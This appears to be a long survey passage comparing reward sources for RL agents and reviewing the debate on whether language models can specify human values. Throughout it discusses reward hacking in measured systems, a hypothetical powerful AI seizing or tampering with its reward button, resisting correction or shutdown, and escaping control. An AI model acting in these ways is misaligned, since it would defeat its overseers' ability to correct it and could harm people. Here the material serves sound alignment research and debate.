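A language model's value estimates are sometimes wrong, but so are hand-written rewards and learned values, so it is more useful to compare all three on the same task than to look at the model's errors alone. Few studies make this comparison, and most of those that do involve games or robots.

### Supplying the reward instead of the action

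*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also led the work on Motif, makes the broadest comparison. It tests two ways of using language models. In the first, GPT-4o chose every action, with examples of expert behaviour in its prompt, and could criticise its own plan. In the second, a smaller open model supplied a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on that reward alone. The researchers tested both on five hard web tasks (MiniWob), the word-guessing game Wordle, NetHack, and three tasks for a simulated robot arm (MetaWorld).

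The reward was obtained in four ways: a rating from 0 to 5, pairwise choices fitted as in Motif, code, and the similarity between a state and a description of the goal. Only the pairwise choices produced useful rewards in all four settings. Ratings did nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack, and similarity did worst overall. GPT-4o matched the agent trained on pairwise choices on the web tasks, where actions are closest to ordinary language, but not in the other settings.

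One likely reason is that the models couldn't predict what actions would do. When the researchers directly asked them to predict the next observation, their accuracy was 65% on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack. Judging that an open door is better than a closed one doesn't require such predictions.

The comparison favours the reward in one respect, because the agent had practice that GPT-4o lacked. The researchers therefore also trained a language model to act, using up to a million samples from the environment.

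| Method, after a million samples | Success rate | Computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 9% | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Language model trained to imitate experts | 87% | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 65% | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Small agent trained on pairwise choices | 72% | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Imitation had the highest success rate, but it needed a large set of expert demonstrations and about 350 times as much computation as the small agent. The advantage of supplying the reward was therefore efficiency. GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-6 Astra has since won NetHack by acting directly, so the gap between how well language models judge and how well they act may now be much smaller.

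Averaged over the four settings, agents scored 89.9 with the reward from the language model's pairwise choices and 86.3 with the human-designed reward. Klissarov and colleagues don't conclude that language models write better rewards than people, because an expert can always add more knowledge to a hand-written reward. The result agrees with that of Motif, whose agent beat one trained on the game score.

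### What fine-tuning changed

The 89.9 depends partly on extra training for the image model, PaliGemma. On one of the robot tasks, sweeping an object into a hole, PaliGemma's rewards were so poor that the agent succeeded only 15% of the time. The researchers had GPT-4o write captions for images of the task and trained PaliGemma to reproduce them. About 100 captioned images were enough for a large improvement, and PaliGemma lost little of its general ability. When they trained the same model to choose actions instead, any large gain on the task wiped out its general knowledge, which an agent in an open-ended environment needs when it meets something unfamiliar.

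A better prompt can sometimes correct a language model's value estimates without any training. When the researchers altered the colour code in Wordle, the model's preferences correlated very poorly with the correct values, but hints about the new rules restored the correlation. Someone has to know the rules to write such hints, however, and an agent in an unfamiliar building may not have access to anyone who does.

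### Rewards written as code

The best-known system that writes rewards as code is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, tested on 29 simulated robot tasks. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A separate agent trains on each one.
3. The system scores the agents on the task and keeps the reward that produced the best agent.
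4. GPT-4 reads how the parts of that reward changed during training, then writes 16 revisions.

With five rounds and five independent searches, this takes up to 400 training runs per task. In 83% of cases, Eureka's rewards beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, and the average normalised improvement was 52%. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which makes the result more impressive. However, Eureka chose its rewards using the same task score that was used to compare them with the human rewards.

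Code also needs good information. When Klissarov and colleagues compared code with pairwise choices on the MetaWorld tasks, they supplied an expert demonstration for images and background knowledge of the environment for position readings.

| Source of the reward | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Code by Llama 3 70B, from position readings | 0% | 10% |
| Code by GPT-4o, from position readings | 5% | 76% |
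| Code by GPT-4o, from images | 0% | 79% |
| Pairwise choices by PaliGemma, from images | 72% | not tested |

The three highest figures are within each other's margins of error, so pairwise choices did about as well as code, with a much smaller model and less information.

### What code shows and what it leaves out

The great advantage of code is that a person can read it. Suppose a language model writes this reward for the agent with the locked door:

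$$r = 0.5h + 0.3e^{-d} + 5u$$

Here $h$ is 1 while the agent holds the key, $d$ is its distance from the door, and $u$ is 1 in the step when the door opens, which ends the episode. An agent standing at the door with the key earns 5.8 by opening it, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it earns $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$ by standing there forever. A designer can find this flaw by hand from the formula and fix it by raising the last weight above 7.2. With a reward network like Motif's, the designer would probably have to see the agent stay at the door before finding the flaw.

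The designer could also treat the first two terms as a potential and reward only changes in them, which would not change the best policy. Model-written rewards don't usually have this form, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that its own rewards don't.

Code can use only the variables it has. If the simulator doesn't record who owns the key, no formula over its variables can distinguish borrowing it from stealing it. A program could ask a language model about the scene, but then the value would come from the language model again.

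*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes a related limitation of Eureka, which can refine a reward but can't define good performance, so somebody else has to measure it. *RDA* (2026) describes a successor that uses a vision-language model to inspect the agent's behaviour, whereas Eureka's model receives only statistics. In an environment without a score, a search for reward code may therefore still need value estimates to choose between candidates.

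### Eureka's successors on equal budgets

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six of these methods, using the same amount of training for each. Most performed similarly, and only four of 30 design choices clearly helped. In Eureka's original tests, revising rewards beat sampling more first attempts. In the new comparison, with 16 candidates in total, the number of rounds made little difference on seven of ten tasks, but revisions helped on three of the harder ones.

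The researchers then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second over 21 tasks. The second-ranked method used a vision-language model's ratings of the agents instead of the task score. These results are good evidence for combining code with value estimates. However, both methods were built from RDA, which was less reliable on tasks with humanoid robots and with robots that care for patients. The researchers suspect that pictures don't show enough in those tasks.

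The same study found serious faults in hand-written rewards. Of 67 policies trained to control a humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

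People can read a reward and still miss what it leaves out. The human study was small, with two of the paper's authors as raters, but hopping backwards is easy to tell from walking, so that finding doesn't need a large sample.

### Values learned from people

People's judgements are the obvious standard for what people want, but they are slow to collect. Motif used 500,000 comparisons, which would take one person about 35 forty-hour weeks at ten seconds each.

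There is little direct evidence on how much worse an agent performs when its rewards come from a model instead of a person. The clearest comes from real robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on 45,000 scored robot episodes and used it to reward a robot as it learned. The robot did better with these rewards than with those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robotics, but human-provided rewards worked best.

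A little human feedback can be enough to correct a score. Ma and colleagues had a person describe in words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward code to match. The new runner was slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its safer, steadier gait. The correction took a few comments instead of thousands of labels, though this example covers only one behaviour.

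Human judgement also has limits. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* agreed closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at only 0.26 for humanoids, compared with 0.78 for simpler arm tasks. Some of that gap comes from the faulty benchmark, and some from the video, which doesn't show force or exact speed. People noticed when the camera angle hid the result, while the vision-language model scored those clips anyway.

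### Values learned from experience

An agent's own results are the most direct evidence of what leads to success, provided there are enough of them. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, trained a small language model to imitate experts and then let it explore, recording its attempts as a tree. They worked backwards from the final results to give every action a value:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

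where the maximum covers only actions the agent tried. If picking up the key led to an open door two steps later, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, picking it up gets a value of 0.81, even if other branches after it failed. A network learns these values, and the agent then samples several actions at each step and takes the one with the highest.

The table gives average scores out of 100 in a simulated shop and in text versions of science experiments and household chores. The science and household scores cover only cases absent from training.

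| Method | Shopping | Science | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 choosing actions | 63.2 | 64.4 | 38.1 |
| Small model after imitation | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of six attempts by that model | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

QLASS beat a method that made six attempts and used the true results to pick the best one. With 1,000 shopping demonstrations instead of 1,938, QLASS still scored 67.3, while imitation alone fell to 21.7. However, QLASS still explored all 1,938 training tasks. Training took one or two days for shopping and four or five for the other environments, on four or eight GPUs.

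No prompted model scored the actions, so these results don't show that learned values beat prompted ones. Language Agent Tree Search used prompted scores and averaged 75.9 in the same shop, but it also used a larger model and could restart its search after a failure.

Learned values can also be weakest where an agent most needs guidance. In *V-VLAPS*, Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) added a small value network to a robot planner that already used tree search. With ten minutes of search per episode, the planner succeeded in 87.4% of episodes with or without the network. With thirty minutes, it succeeded in 91.6% with the network and 88.4% without. Far from the goal, the network gave nearly the same low value to every option, so it helped only once the search had gone deep enough. The network had trained on the same tasks it was tested on, including four of the ten starting positions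 used to test each task, so these results are only a mild test of how it handles unfamiliar situations.

Another learned value costs almost nothing extra. The formula for a policy with a KL penalty, given in the section on training, can be rearranged into

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. An action that training made more likely must have a higher value than average. In the lamp room example with $\lambda = 0.05$, training raises the probability of opening the door from 10% to 83%. The formula then recovers the 0.19 difference between the two actions' Q-values. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scored agents' steps from such a pair of models and predicted success better than trained reward models or a strong prompted judge did. The method requires the probabilities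 of both models, and an agent whose training covered something like the current task.

### Trained and prompted judges on unfamiliar tasks

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that their two small trained models ranked first and fourth of 22 on a benchmark of 2,831 real robot episodes, ahead of much larger prompted models. The ranking matters because, in their simulations, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the agent trained with it. But the test episodes came from the same collections as the training data, and one of the two models led to no consistent success on the unfamiliar simulated tasks in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*.

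In November, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, traced much of the weakness of prompted judges to the question. They showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that rewarded the difference between successive frames, so any movement counted as progress. Their remedy separates seeing from judging:

1. One query lists all the objects in the scene, relevant or not.
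2. A second describes what the robot did, without knowing the task.
3. A third reads the task and the description, states what success would look like, and scores each moment from 0 to 1.

With Gemini 3 Flash, this method roughly matched the best trained reward models on three benchmarks, including one designed for unfamiliar tasks. With GPT-6 Astra, it beat all seven alternatives on every benchmark. On three real robot tasks, it raised success rates by 95%, 15% and 45% compared with other prompted and trained reward models. The researchers created one of the benchmarks themselves, but another was the benchmark on which Lee and colleagues' models had done well.

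The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text, where judges that generate their verdicts generalize better to new kinds of data than models that output only a score. A well-prompted frontier model is therefore probably the better judge of a new robot task today. For software agents, the result from *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* suggests the opposite, so the advantage isn't general.

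### The sources side by side

The table summarises these comparisons, together with the failures described in the previous section. Some entries are necessarily rough.

| | Prompted language model | Reward model distilled from it | Reward code | People's judgements | Agent's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None, or a few examples | A varied sample of observations | Named variables, and a way to compare agents | Many hours of labelling | Many attempts with known results |
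| Cost per decision | High | Very low | Almost none, after costly searches | Very high, unless a model learns from the labels | Low |
| Coverage of new situations | Broad | Limited to observations like the sample | Limited to its variables | Broad for a person, narrower for a trained model | Poor until the agent has tried them |
| Ease of inspection | Readable reasons, which may be misleading | Poor | Good | People can explain their answers | Poor, but results can test it |
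| Ease of exploitation | Moderate, and sensitive to wording | High if the labels are never updated | High if a variable is missing | Low with full information, higher from video | Low, unless the environment's reward is faulty |
| Ease of correction | Rewrite the prompt, then check the effects | Relabel and retrain | Edit a line, then retrain the agent | Collect more labels | Gather more experience |

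### Choosing a source, or a mixture

Reward code is the natural first choice when a simulator can measure success and training takes little compute. Eureka's results are strong, and the designer can add a limit on force before the robot touches anyone. A system that rewrites the robot's control program after each trial, such as the one in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), uses much less compute than hundreds of training runs, but its best performance is lower.

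In an unfamiliar environment with no results yet, a prompted language model is the only one of these sources that can give useful value estimates. An agent that needs millions of rewards can use a reward model distilled from the language model. For robots, the judge should describe the video before it is told the task.

As results arrive, they should gradually replace the language model's guesses. A simple method is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its error variance. Suppose the model gives a corridor a 70% chance of success, and its past estimates have had a standard error of 20 points. The agent then succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, a rate of 20% with a standard error of about 13 points. The combined estimate is 34%, and after 20 successes in 100 attempts it would be 22%. The early guess matters most for places the agent has hardly visited, where learned values are least reliable.

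An agent can learn from experience that a key opens a door, but not whether taking the key is theft. People's judgements should settle the important moral cases, and a prompted model can extend those judgements to cases nobody labelled, which classifiers trained on moral labels handle poorly. Hand-written code is best kept for limits that someone can measure.

Whichever mixture trains the agent, something else should evaluate it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using the same family of judges for training and evaluation makes the test circular, and suggests an unrelated judge, a set of human verdicts or a result that a program can check. For the agent in the building, that result could come from a sensor on the door.

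## Whether such estimates could specify human values for a powerful agent

If a household robot learns the wrong values, its owner can switch it off and retrain it. An agent much more capable than its designers might prevent that, so its goals would have to be right, or at least harmless, from the start. The value identification problem is to find a function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from worthless ones well enough to guide such an agent. A merit estimate is a natural candidate because it assigns a number to a described outcome.

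Let $V(x)$ be how good outcome $x$ really is by human standards, and let $U(x)$ be the number the function gives it. An agent that maximises $U$ will bring about

$$x^* = \arg\max_x U(x)$$

where the maximum covers every outcome the agent can reach. What matters to people is $V(x^*)$. This can be terrible even if $U$ and $V$ agree on every outcome anyone has thought of, because a powerful agent can reach outcomes that nobody has thought of.

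### Complexity and extreme solutions

Much of the early work on specifying human values came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish is fulfilled when she is thrown out of the building. If the wish also required her to survive, she could still be horribly burned. Yudkowsky argues that a full description of what a person would judge to be good is finite but very long, so any short wish leaves something out.

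The article *Edge instantiation* describes a second difficulty, also called edge instantiation. The outcome with the highest score tends to be a strange extreme, even when typical high-scoring outcomes are fine. The researcher Bill Hibbard once suggested using pictures of smiling faces to teach AI systems to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Halving the diameter of each face allows eight times as many to be made from the same material, so the count is highest when the faces are as small as they can be while still being recognised as faces. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed more generally that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. For example, maximising human safety would leave people with no freedom.

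The article also explains why simple repairs may fail. Suppose an agent has to fill a cauldron with four buckets of water, and the designer worries that it will flood the room:

- If the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build helpers that build more helpers, which move the rest.
- If the designer gives it a utility of 1 for any cauldron with at least four buckets of water in it and 0 otherwise, it can keep refilling the cauldron to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.
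- If the designer tells it to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999, flooding the room still qualifies. Some other part of the planner might then prefer that plan, perhaps because it takes up less disk space.

A weak agent may show no sign of the problem. For example, an agent that can produce smiles only by pleasing people will look safe until it gains other ways to produce them. This is a hypothesis about agents far more capable than today's, but reward hacking that has already been measured, such as Motif's hallucinated Oracle, looks like a small version of it.

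### Barnett's argument

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic about value identification. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Value identification requires a function that people can query about any outcome. A system that merely understands human values isn't enough, because it might lie or stay silent.
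2. People can openly ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and it gives an answer they can read.
3. Its answers are nearly as reliable as an average person's, and models that also handle images will soon close the gap.
4. An average person's reliability is good enough.
5. An adequate function is therefore within reach.

Barnett doesn't conclude that alignment is solved, because somebody still has to get an AI system to care about the function's answers.

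Part of the argument is historical. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and in a 2017 talk described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room while filling a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett takes such passages as evidence that MIRI expected specifying values to be hard in itself, apart from the difficulty of making an AI care about them. To support the fourth premise, Barnett notes that Yudkowsky's essay about wishes describes the target as the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary person can supply.

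The third premise has held up fairly well for ordinary outcomes. For instance, GPT-5.4 was more accurate at predicting which of two lives a person would prefer than another person's choice was. The first premise is weaker than it looks, because models' preference judgements are inconsistent, which suggests that there may be no single function to query. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, and most of the replies concern either that premise or the problem Barnett set aside.

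### Replies from Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares

Yudkowsky replied that getting a superintelligence to predict human judgements had never seemed hard. In his view, the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, and the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much has to be put there. Better prediction, on this view, does not help with the hard part. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024.

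Barnett replied that the post had argued that a usable function removes much of the difficulty created by the complexity of human values, and had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people. He argued that an AI could care about the output of one program instead of a long list of human values, and that a short piece of code that queries a language model about what is good is enough to refer to that program.

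Bensinger objected that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short as code that queries a model, yet nobody thinks it would solve part of the alignment problem. People can already do ordinary moral reasoning, so Barnett needs to explain what a model with the same ability adds.

A language model can quickly make hundreds of thousands of comparisons without anyone's help, and it can take in far more of the context than a stranger on the phone could. Barnett sees the function mainly as a good reward model, and gave this general strategy a more than 50% chance of working for roughly human-level AI, provided that researchers also solve the problem of making the AI care.

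Yudkowsky also objected in 2024 that even a perfect function has to exist as a physical object that the AI can interfere with. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, partly because judging work is usually easier than producing it and partly because they could use other software to help. But the evidence that judging is easier is mixed, and comes from cases where nobody was trying to corrupt the judge.

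Soares argues that the function would have to identify which futures are worth pursuing with enormous power. Knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre isn't enough for that. Soares doubts that ordinary people can directly name concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", at least in a form suitable for a superintelligence. A model that matches people's answers would therefore have the same limitation.

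Barnett asked whether this means that nobody can identify such concepts. Soares replied that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by having the AI work out what those people would want after more thought. But this process should refer to the people themselves, because if it refers to a language model's imitation of them, small flaws in the imitation's reasoning could grow into large differences in the result.

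### Where the two sides talk past each other

Barnett uses "specifying values" to mean producing something outside the AI that people can consult, while Yudkowsky means getting the values into the AI's own preferences. Progress on the first isn't necessarily progress on the second, so Barnett can be right that GPT-4 is a surprisingly good source of judgements, and Yudkowsky can also be right that this doesn't make any AI act on them.

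"Human values" also has two meanings in the debate. Barnett mostly means what people say when asked. MIRI's writers often mean what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. A model can reproduce the first by imitating people, but the second may require moral ideas that nobody has had yet. Barnett regards coherent extrapolated volition as an ideal to hope for, and points out that Yudkowsky has set the much lower bar of an AI that isn't almost certain to kill everyone.

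The largest difference is between reliability on ordinary outcomes and reliability on the highest-rated ones. Suppose a judge passes Barnett's test because it agrees with people on all but one plan in a million, but those exceptions are disastrous plans that get the highest possible rating. An agent that considers ten random plans has a 0.001% chance of finding such a plan. An agent that considers ten million has a 99.995% chance, and it will choose the plan because of its rating, so the judge fails Soares's test.

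Barnett conceded in the discussion that a human-level specification might fail when a superintelligence optimises it to the extreme, and that better supervision methods would be needed by then. Soares conceded that indirect approaches are probably broadly right. They disagree less about superintelligence than the tone of the exchange suggests. Their remaining disagreement is about how much a judge of ordinary quality helps before superintelligence arrives.

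Bensinger also doesn't think that AI needs better moral judgement than people have. An AI that accepts correction and shuts down when told to would need much less information in its goals than one that behaves like a trustworthy human. Bensinger expects even this kind of AI to be hard to build, because training an AI to be highly competent works against these behaviours, and because nobody can safely train a superintelligence through practice not to destroy the world.

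### The Deep Value Benchmark

Neither side's argument shows whether models learn the values behind people's choices or just features that happen to accompany them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this. It gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatment options. By coincidence, all these doctors specialise in family medicine. An assistant that has learned the patient's value will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned to match the specialty will recommend only family doctors.

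The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. In each set of examples, a user's choices always match both a value and a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer options that avoid harm and are written in formal language to options that promote justice and are written in informal language. The test question swaps the features, so the model has to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm, written informally, or justice, written formally. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

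The researchers used 11 values, including justice, loyalty to promises and tradition, and 20 pairs of superficial features that people had rated as neutral and non-moral. The questions covered eight areas, such as health care and finance. Nine models made 104,725 usable predictions, and the average score was 30%. Every model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. The table shows the average and three of the models under different instructions.

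| Model | Standard prompt | Reasoning before answering | Told to follow the deeper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 30% | 25% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The value also mattered, with scores of 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism.

Showing the models more examples made no difference. They scored 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. This is what one should expect, because the value and the feature predict every example equally well. If $D$ stands for the examples, Bayes' rule gives

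$$\frac{P(\text{value} \mid D)}{P(\text{feature} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{value})}{P(\text{feature})}$$

so the examples can't favour either explanation. The benchmark therefore measures what a model assumes before it has evidence to separate the two. A preference for the feature isn't necessarily a mistake, since some users really do care about formal language.

The results with explicit instructions are more worrying, because the instructions removed any doubt about what the model should predict, yet the average score rose only to 33%. When Ashkinaze and colleagues named the values and asked models which option matched which value, the models were highly accurate. They could evidently recognise a named value but had trouble inferring it from choices.

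It isn't clear that people would do much better. In one validation study, participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them the user's value first. None of the human studies asked people to infer the value from examples and then apply it after the swap. The newest models tested date from April 2025, and the standard prompt limited them to a few words, so current models that reason at length may do better.

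The benchmark is most relevant to agents that infer what people want from their choices. It doesn't refute Barnett's proposal to ask a model directly whether an outcome is good. It also doesn't test Soares's objection, because no agent searched for outcomes that would fool the models.

### How fragile values are

Fragility of value is the claim that if an agent optimises hard enough for slightly wrong values, the result will be worth almost nothing to people. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future in which the specification leaves out boredom, so people relive a single perfect experience forever.

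Some errors in a value function do much more harm than others. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources between two goods, and the true value is $V = \ln a + \ln b$. The best division is 50 and 50. If the agent's function gives the goods weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent divides the resources 60 to 40, which is as good as dividing 98 units evenly. If one weight is 2.47 times the other, the result is as good as dividing 91 units evenly. But if the function leaves out the second good, $b$ falls to 0 and $V$ falls without limit. The function's shape also matters. If it were linear, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would lead the agent to give all 100 units to the first good.

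A language model's value estimates seem unlikely to omit boredom or freedom, since people have written so much about both. This makes the estimates a much better starting point than a short hand-written list of values. It is less clear whether the model would still give boredom and freedom the right weight in a future unlike anything in its training text.

In *Fragility of value vs LLMs*, a 2022 forum discussion, someone proposed using a language model's predictions of human approval as a powerful agent's utility function. For such an agent, understanding values and having them would be the same thing. Several replies pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model misjudges but a person would judge correctly. A strong enough optimiser would in effect search for such inputs, and it could also get past any detector meant to catch unfamiliar inputs.

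Another reply explained why making models more robust in general might not solve this. A bad liar has to tell the truth to avoid getting caught lying, but a better liar can lie without getting caught. Whether the agent should then tell the truth or just avoid getting caught depends on what its designers wanted, and training it to be more capable won't settle that.

### Using the estimate as a starting point

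One proposal in *Fragility of value vs LLMs* is to use a language model's estimates only as a first guess, which the agent then improves by learning more about what people want. The guess must be good enough that the agent does no irreparable harm while it learns. It must also reflect that people want honesty, want to be able to shut the agent down, and can't fully describe their own values. An agent whose first guess is close enough to human values would have a reason to study them further and correct its mistakes.

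This requires much less of the language model than Barnett's fourth premise does. It resembles how an agent in a new building can start with a language model's guesses and replace them as it sees results. But in a building the agent sees results such as a door opening, while its evidence about values comes from what people say and choose. The Deep Value Benchmark suggests how learning from that evidence could go wrong. If people correct an agent whenever it takes a key from someone's pocket, and all those keys happen to be brass, the agent may learn to avoid brass keys.

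It could avoid this mistake by asking people whether the metal or the pocket was the problem. Some participants in the discussion expected developers to build this ability anyway, since an assistant that buys furniture has to ask what kind of sofa its user likes. Others doubted that asking would be enough for a superhuman agent, which would have to notice distinctions nobody had thought to explain.

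An agent that asks questions only to learn will eventually stop asking, a difficulty Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. In the example of the caretaker's two keys, asking was worth 4 to an agent that was 60% sure, but would be worth only 0.01 to one that was 99.9% sure. If a question carries a penalty of 0.05, the second agent won't ask. That is sensible if its confidence is justified. But if the language model's first guess ruled out the truth, more evidence can make the agent confident in the best of several wrong answers, and it will then have no reason to accept correction.

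The starting estimate also shouldn't hide disagreements. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of current alignment methods, argues that compressing diverse values into one number loses their structure and leaves some people's norms unrepresented. It proposes keeping several dimensions of value separate and having systems ask for clarification. Separate scores would also make the starting estimate easier to revise. New evidence about privacy, for example, could change the privacy score without changing the others. The agent would still need a rule for choosing when the scores conflict.

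### Doing without a function to maximise

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts that values are fragile under extreme optimisation but questions whether anyone should build an agent that optimises so hard. He would rather build AI that follows instructions and refuses to take power from people, because even an AI with perfect long-term goals might take over the world to achieve them.

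This suggests using value estimates to judge individual actions rather than to rank every possible future. An agent can reject theft without a precise value for every arrangement of the universe. Its judgements only have to be right for the dangerous options it faces. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though some altered images fool them.

Errors still matter in this design, though less. An agent with a long-term goal may look for a harmful action that its rules don't quite cover, as the agent with the 50-kilogram limit did. Its judgements also have to be reliable the first time it has a real opportunity to take control. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motivations in AI systems smarter than people. Carlsmith hopes to use earlier, less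 capable systems to find a better approach.

### Results that would change minds

More correct answers to moral questions would change little. Barnett already expects them, and Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to be able to give them.

A more useful experiment would keep a language model judge fixed while increasingly capable agents optimise its scores, and have well-informed people rate the outcomes separately. If their ratings kept rising with the judge's scores, even for the strongest agents, Soares's objection would be much weaker. If their ratings peaked and then fell, and better judges delayed the fall only slightly, Barnett's fourth premise would look wrong for powerful agents. Repeating the experiment with newer judges and agents would show whether judges or agents are improving faster.

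Barnett asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that people can do but models won't be able to do by, say, 2028. If such a gap persisted, it would count against the third premise. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. If the model independently proposed something like coherent extrapolated volition, that would be some evidence that it can think deeply about the problem, though Soares considers this only loosely related to the ability that matters.

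Answering Yudkowsky's objection requires a different kind of evidence, such as a method that reliably gives an AI a chosen goal and lets researchers confirm that it has no others. Another participant in the debate would have found it encouraging if users couldn't trick models into breaking their rules, even without input or output filters.

None of these experiments can safely include an agent strong enough to escape control, and edge instantiation may appear only when an agent gains new options. Good results from weaker agents would still be informative. Carlsmith points out that anyone who treats misbehaviour in today's models as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat their good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.
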